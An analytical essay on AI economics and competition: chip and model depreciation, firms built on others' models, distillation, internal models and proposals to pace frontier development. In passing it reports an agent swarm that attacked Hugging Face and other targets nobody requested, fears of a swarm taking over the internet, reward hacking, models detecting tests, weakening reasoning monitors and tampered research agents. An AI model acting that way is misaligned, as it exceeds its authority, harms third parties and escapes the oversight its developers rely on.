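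Shorter contracts would reduce the risk, but they cost more. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, Anthropic told investors that $5 billion of short-term computing capacity was a primary cause of its third-quarter loss. It also said that such capacity costs significantly more than multiyear deals. A developer therefore has to choose between paying extra for flexibility and betting that it will have a competitive model every year for a decade. Anthropic can survive some bad quarters, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

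Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build its successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Cheaper research would help only if the new models lasted long enough. Suppose AI cuts the development cost of the $1 billion model in the example to $500 million, but rivals' AI also shortens the model's life from six months to three. The model then brings in $450 million, so the company loses $50 million, the same loss per dollar spent as before. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make research much cheaper without making it more profitable.

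### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Chips and models lose value separately. When a developer replaces a model, it can run the new one on the same chips, so the chips may last through several generations of models, though people disagree about how many.

Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips stay useful for one to three years, but that companies spread their cost over five or six. He cites an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used chips last one or two years, three at most, because of heat and electrical stress. New chips also make old ones obsolete. For example, Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the older H100.

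The lifetime a company assumes for its hardware has a large effect on its reported profits. Kshirsagar supposes that Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware. Spread over six years, that appears in the accounts as a cost of about $6.5 billion a year, but if the chips last only three years, the true cost is about $13 billion a year. He thinks the lower figure helps large companies and their partners sell AI cheaply while customers are choosing suppliers. He says he is open to being wrong.

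Companies that make or rent out chips disagree. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said six-year-old A100 chips were still running at full capacity. The same month, the head of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said a new customer had taken some H100s from 2022 at 95% of the original price after the previous contract ended. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last. But Anthropic, which pays for chips, has signed five-year leases for Google's chips.

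An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs in electricity and upkeep. Suppose it earns $2 an hour and costs 40 cents to run. If a new chip does four times as much work for the same cost, the price of computing could eventually fall to a quarter of what it was. The old chip would then earn 50 cents an hour, barely more than it costs to run. The price won't fall that far while demand exceeds supply, so the present shortage keeps old chips valuable, but a glut could quickly make them obsolete. A lack of electricity makes old chips less valuable, because an owner with a fixed power supply gains by replacing them with new ones.

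Both sides could be partly right, because a chip can stay in use for six years and still lose most of its value in three. If its earnings fall by 40% a year, it earns 82% of its six-year total in the first three years. A company that spreads the chip's cost evenly over six years would have recorded only half of that cost by then.

### What a new model does to firms that build on it

Thousands of firms sell products that rely on someone else's model, such as tools for reviewing contracts or answering customers' emails. These firms don't pay to train the model, but a new release can make part of their work unnecessary. For example, early models could process only a few pages at a time, so some firms wrote software to split long documents into pieces. They lost that advantage when newer models could process whole books.

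Zhang and Zhang call this danger the Wrapper Trap, after "wrapper", a dismissive name for a product that adds little to the model underneath. They imagine tasks lined up from simple to complex. The model can do every task up to a certain point without help, and the firm makes its money from the tasks just beyond that point. As the model improves, it can do some of the firm's tasks without help too.

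To avoid shrinking, a firm has to add new abilities to its product at a yearly rate of at least μ + ξg. Here μ is the rate of ordinary decay, g is the rate at which models improve, and ξ is how much the product overlaps with a model's general abilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose μ is 5% and g is 50%. A simple tool for asking questions about PDFs, with ξ close to 1, would have to add about 55% a year. A product built around a drug company's laboratory procedures, with ξ at 0.2, would have to add 15%.

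The condition leaves out what the firm gains from a better model, which another part of Zhang and Zhang's paper includes. In that part, a firm's output is proportional to O × K^0.4, where O is the value of the software and knowledge it has built around the model and K is the model's ability. If K doubles while O and the staff stay the same, output rises by 32%. The firm's output therefore still rises if the new model makes less than about 24% of that software and knowledge obsolete. The firm may not keep the gain for long, because its competitors can use the same model and cut their prices.

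New models also make some new products possible. If a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step insurance claim rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing the claim without a mistake rises from 36% to 82%. A firm could then sell a service in which people handle only the failures. Lower AI prices can have the same effect. A firm can't profitably charge $20 for a job that uses $30 of AI, but it can once the AI costs $3.

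Firms that depend on low prices take a risk if developers are selling below cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares AI companies to Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices before it had to make a profit, and predicts that public shareholders will demand higher earnings. Anthropic seems to have less need to raise prices suddenly, since its accounts show that it already keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. But that revenue also has to pay for the next model, and a customer that has built its product around one developer is less able to resist an increase.

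A firm can protect itself by building things that stay useful with any model. For example, if it has 5,000 old insurance claims with known correct outcomes, it can test a new model on them within a day of its release and switch if the results are better. A competitor with the same model but no such records would have to learn about the model's mistakes from customers' complaints.

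## What rapid replacement does to competition between companies and states

A firm that buys AI can switch whenever a better model appears, but a developer that falls behind has to catch up. Catching up is easier if models become obsolete quickly and rivals can copy them, because a lead then lasts only a few months. It is harder if each model helps to build the next, because the leader then gets further ahead.

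### When a lead shrinks and when it grows

If a developer is six months ahead of its only rival and its latest model doubles the pace of its research, roughly the acceleration that METR estimated for Anthropic, it will make as much progress in the next year as the rival would make in 24 months. If the rival's pace stays the same, the lead will grow from six months to 18, measured at that pace. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an 18-month lead is 21 points, about the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

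The rival may speed up too. If AI doubles the pace of research for anyone who reaches the leader's starting level, the rival's pace will also double when it gets there after six months. Copying could shorten the lead further. A rival that can match each model four months after the leader finishes it will stay four months behind, however fast the leader works.

| What the rival does | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
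|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 18 | 18 |
| Doubles its pace on reaching the leader's starting level | 12 | 6 |
| Copies each model within four months | 8 | 4 |

In the last two rows, the leader is further ahead in ability than the lag in months suggests, because everyone now makes more progress each month. A rival can stay four months behind for years while the gap in ability between its models and the leader's keeps growing.

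### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Epoch AI estimates that followers have lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. That would imply a pace of 24 points a year, well above the 14 that Epoch AI estimated for the best models from late 2024. Averages of a few uneven jumps needn't match exactly, but these figures are what we would expect if the frontier had sped up and the followers had stayed the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew.

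Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reached a similar estimate by comparing the length of task that models can complete, which put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead. That is a good reason to distrust the trends, since a company that learns mainly by copying can't overtake the model it copies. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

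Open models lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The longer figure is probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

Governments and large companies can run the strongest open models, but most people who are free to download the weights can't. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top closed model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below.

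### How followers keep up

Followers can learn from closed models through distillation, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that this works so well because data has driven most recent progress. Anyone with access to a model can collect its answers, but not the training tricks and design details behind it. He reasons that followers would find it harder to catch up if the tricks mattered more.

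The copying can be on a very large scale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had conducted about 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on programming by AI agents. A campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, involved 151 million exchanges.

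How much this helps is uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Other figures give a similar lead. If each tripling of training computation adds about seven ECI points, 16 times the computation would add about 18 points, or roughly 13 months of progress at the pace OpenAI measured. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation.

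ChinaTalk accepts that figure for distillation's share as a starting point but argues that followers gain in other ways too. For example, a company that waits a few months can buy the same practice environments for training its models at perhaps a tenth of the price. The figure is based on scarce evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it is only a rough estimate.

American companies have begun to hide most of their models' reasoning to protect the models from being copied. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%.

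These defenses are weakest in programming. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every step, and someone trying to copy the model can check the resulting code by running it. AI research is mostly software work, so the skill that most helps a leader build its next model is also among the easiest for a rival to copy.

### Models that stay inside the company

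A rival can't copy a model by questioning it until it has access to the model. If the leader waits four months before releasing a new model and copying takes another four, the rival will be eight months behind. The leader can use the model in its own research throughout those eight months.

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He was describing a lead in the models customers could use, and a company can lose sales by waiting but still keep its lead in research.

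OpenAI also has a stronger model than the ones it sells. Mowshowitz notes that the company's chart of pretraining progress shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model. Comparisons of released models therefore understate how far ahead the leaders are. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for this, since there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly.

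An internal model can also be a target for spies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that AI research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who tampered with such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. While stealing a model's weights gives a rival only one generation, this tampering could affect several generations of the company's models.

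### Why testing at release comes late

Governments have mostly tried to control AI at the point when a company releases a model to the public. This makes sense if the main danger comes from customers, such as criminals who use a model to break into computers. It works less well if the company uses the model to help build the next one, because that work can begin months before anyone outside the company sees the model.

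Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed AI system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But they found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Without those figures, a regulator would struggle to tell when the situation had changed. Anthropic voluntarily publishes some of these figures, along with a measure of how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do.

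The American government's early-access arrangement also counts back from a model's release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before they come out. If a company held a model back from February to June, as Anthropic did with Mythos, government testers would first see it in May, when the company could already have been working on the next model for three months.

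The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. According to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), the government ordered Anthropic to stop serving one of them, Claude Fable 5, to foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Firms that relied on the model lost it without notice.

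Such an order can remove a model from the market within hours, but it doesn't necessarily stop the developer's American staff from using it to build the next one. It can also send customers to foreign rivals. In May, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, processed about as much text with the top American companies' models as with the top Chinese companies' models. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, which would give the Chinese companies about 64% of the combined total. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes part of the shift to unpredictable American decisions. Price probably mattered more. In July, the average job in one set of tests cost $2.75 with Fable and four cents with DeepSeek's best model.

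### Proposals to slow the succession

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

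He proposes that each leading company first let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, much as supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

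Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when people first asked for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

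Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to measure how far each had advanced. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using pretraining loss, which falls as a base model gets better at predicting text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A new way to detect misbehavior might meet that condition, because current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, are becoming less reliable.

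On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He sees this as a reason to measure loss, since a benchmark can only test abilities that somebody has thought of.

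Kaplan also admits that a limit on loss has weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their figures are hard to compare, and loss doesn't measure what a model gains from learning to reason after pretraining. Kaplan thinks a limit on loss wouldn't work by itself because of this second problem. In one of his examples, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3.

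A limit could also push companies toward methods it doesn't cover. Kaplan warns that they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models have tended to misbehave less. Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, while the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19. But larger models are also better at detecting that they are being tested, so Kaplan is cautious about the comparison.

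He prefers a combination of measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors inside the company. He would also make a company wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

### How a waiting period would work

A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) had called for such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of a law that would also require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, and regulators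 could block either step, so the law would apply whether or not the model was released.

The company could keep working with its older model while it waited. If a new model doubles the pace of research and the next one takes six months to build, the company normally makes the equivalent of 12 months of progress at the old pace in that time. A three-month wait cuts this by a quarter, to nine months of progress, three with the old model and six with the new one. The wait has more effect when new models come more often. If the company built one every three months, a three-month wait would stop each model from contributing anything except safety work to its immediate successor. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

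Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself, which would reduce progress by about 4% in the six-month example. The company also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Hours after that essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. It relies on standards that companies would agree on among themselves and gives governments no specific role.

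### Would a slowdown give away the lead?

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. Each government suspects that the other would benefit from a slowdown.

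ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down by itself and probably stay ahead. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of those models' answers to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best models would therefore hardly shrink, though the gap between the models on sale would narrow.

Limiting research directly would be a bigger sacrifice, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American companies could then give up half of their computing power and lose only about a quarter of those 13 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips and do more to prevent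 the theft and unauthorized distillation of models.

The weakest assumption in this argument is that China would keep following. If American companies held their research to its old pace while a Chinese company six months behind doubled its own, the Chinese company would catch up after six months and lead by six months after a year. A slowdown by one country is therefore much safer while its rivals depend on copying than after their own models have begun to speed up their research.

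### Other objections

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has plans for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers, to shape the rules and use those rules to keep newcomers out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a newcomer would be exempt at first but come under the same rules as soon as it caught up.

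Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce the danger of customers misusing AI, but companies would still be using the strongest models internally, where outsiders know least about them.

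Outsiders would also have trouble checking that a company had slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run, and nobody will see the run begin. Embedded evaluators could help, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He supports slowing down and wants rules with stronger enforcement.

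Others think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects even a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build such systems first and careful companies can build them safely.

Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his view that the strongest argument for training much smarter models soon is "the need to build defensive systems". A waiting period wouldn't necessarily prevent that work, since Amodei's version exempts safety work. But the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and under Anthropic's 14-day rule, Anthropic decides which experiments count as safety work.
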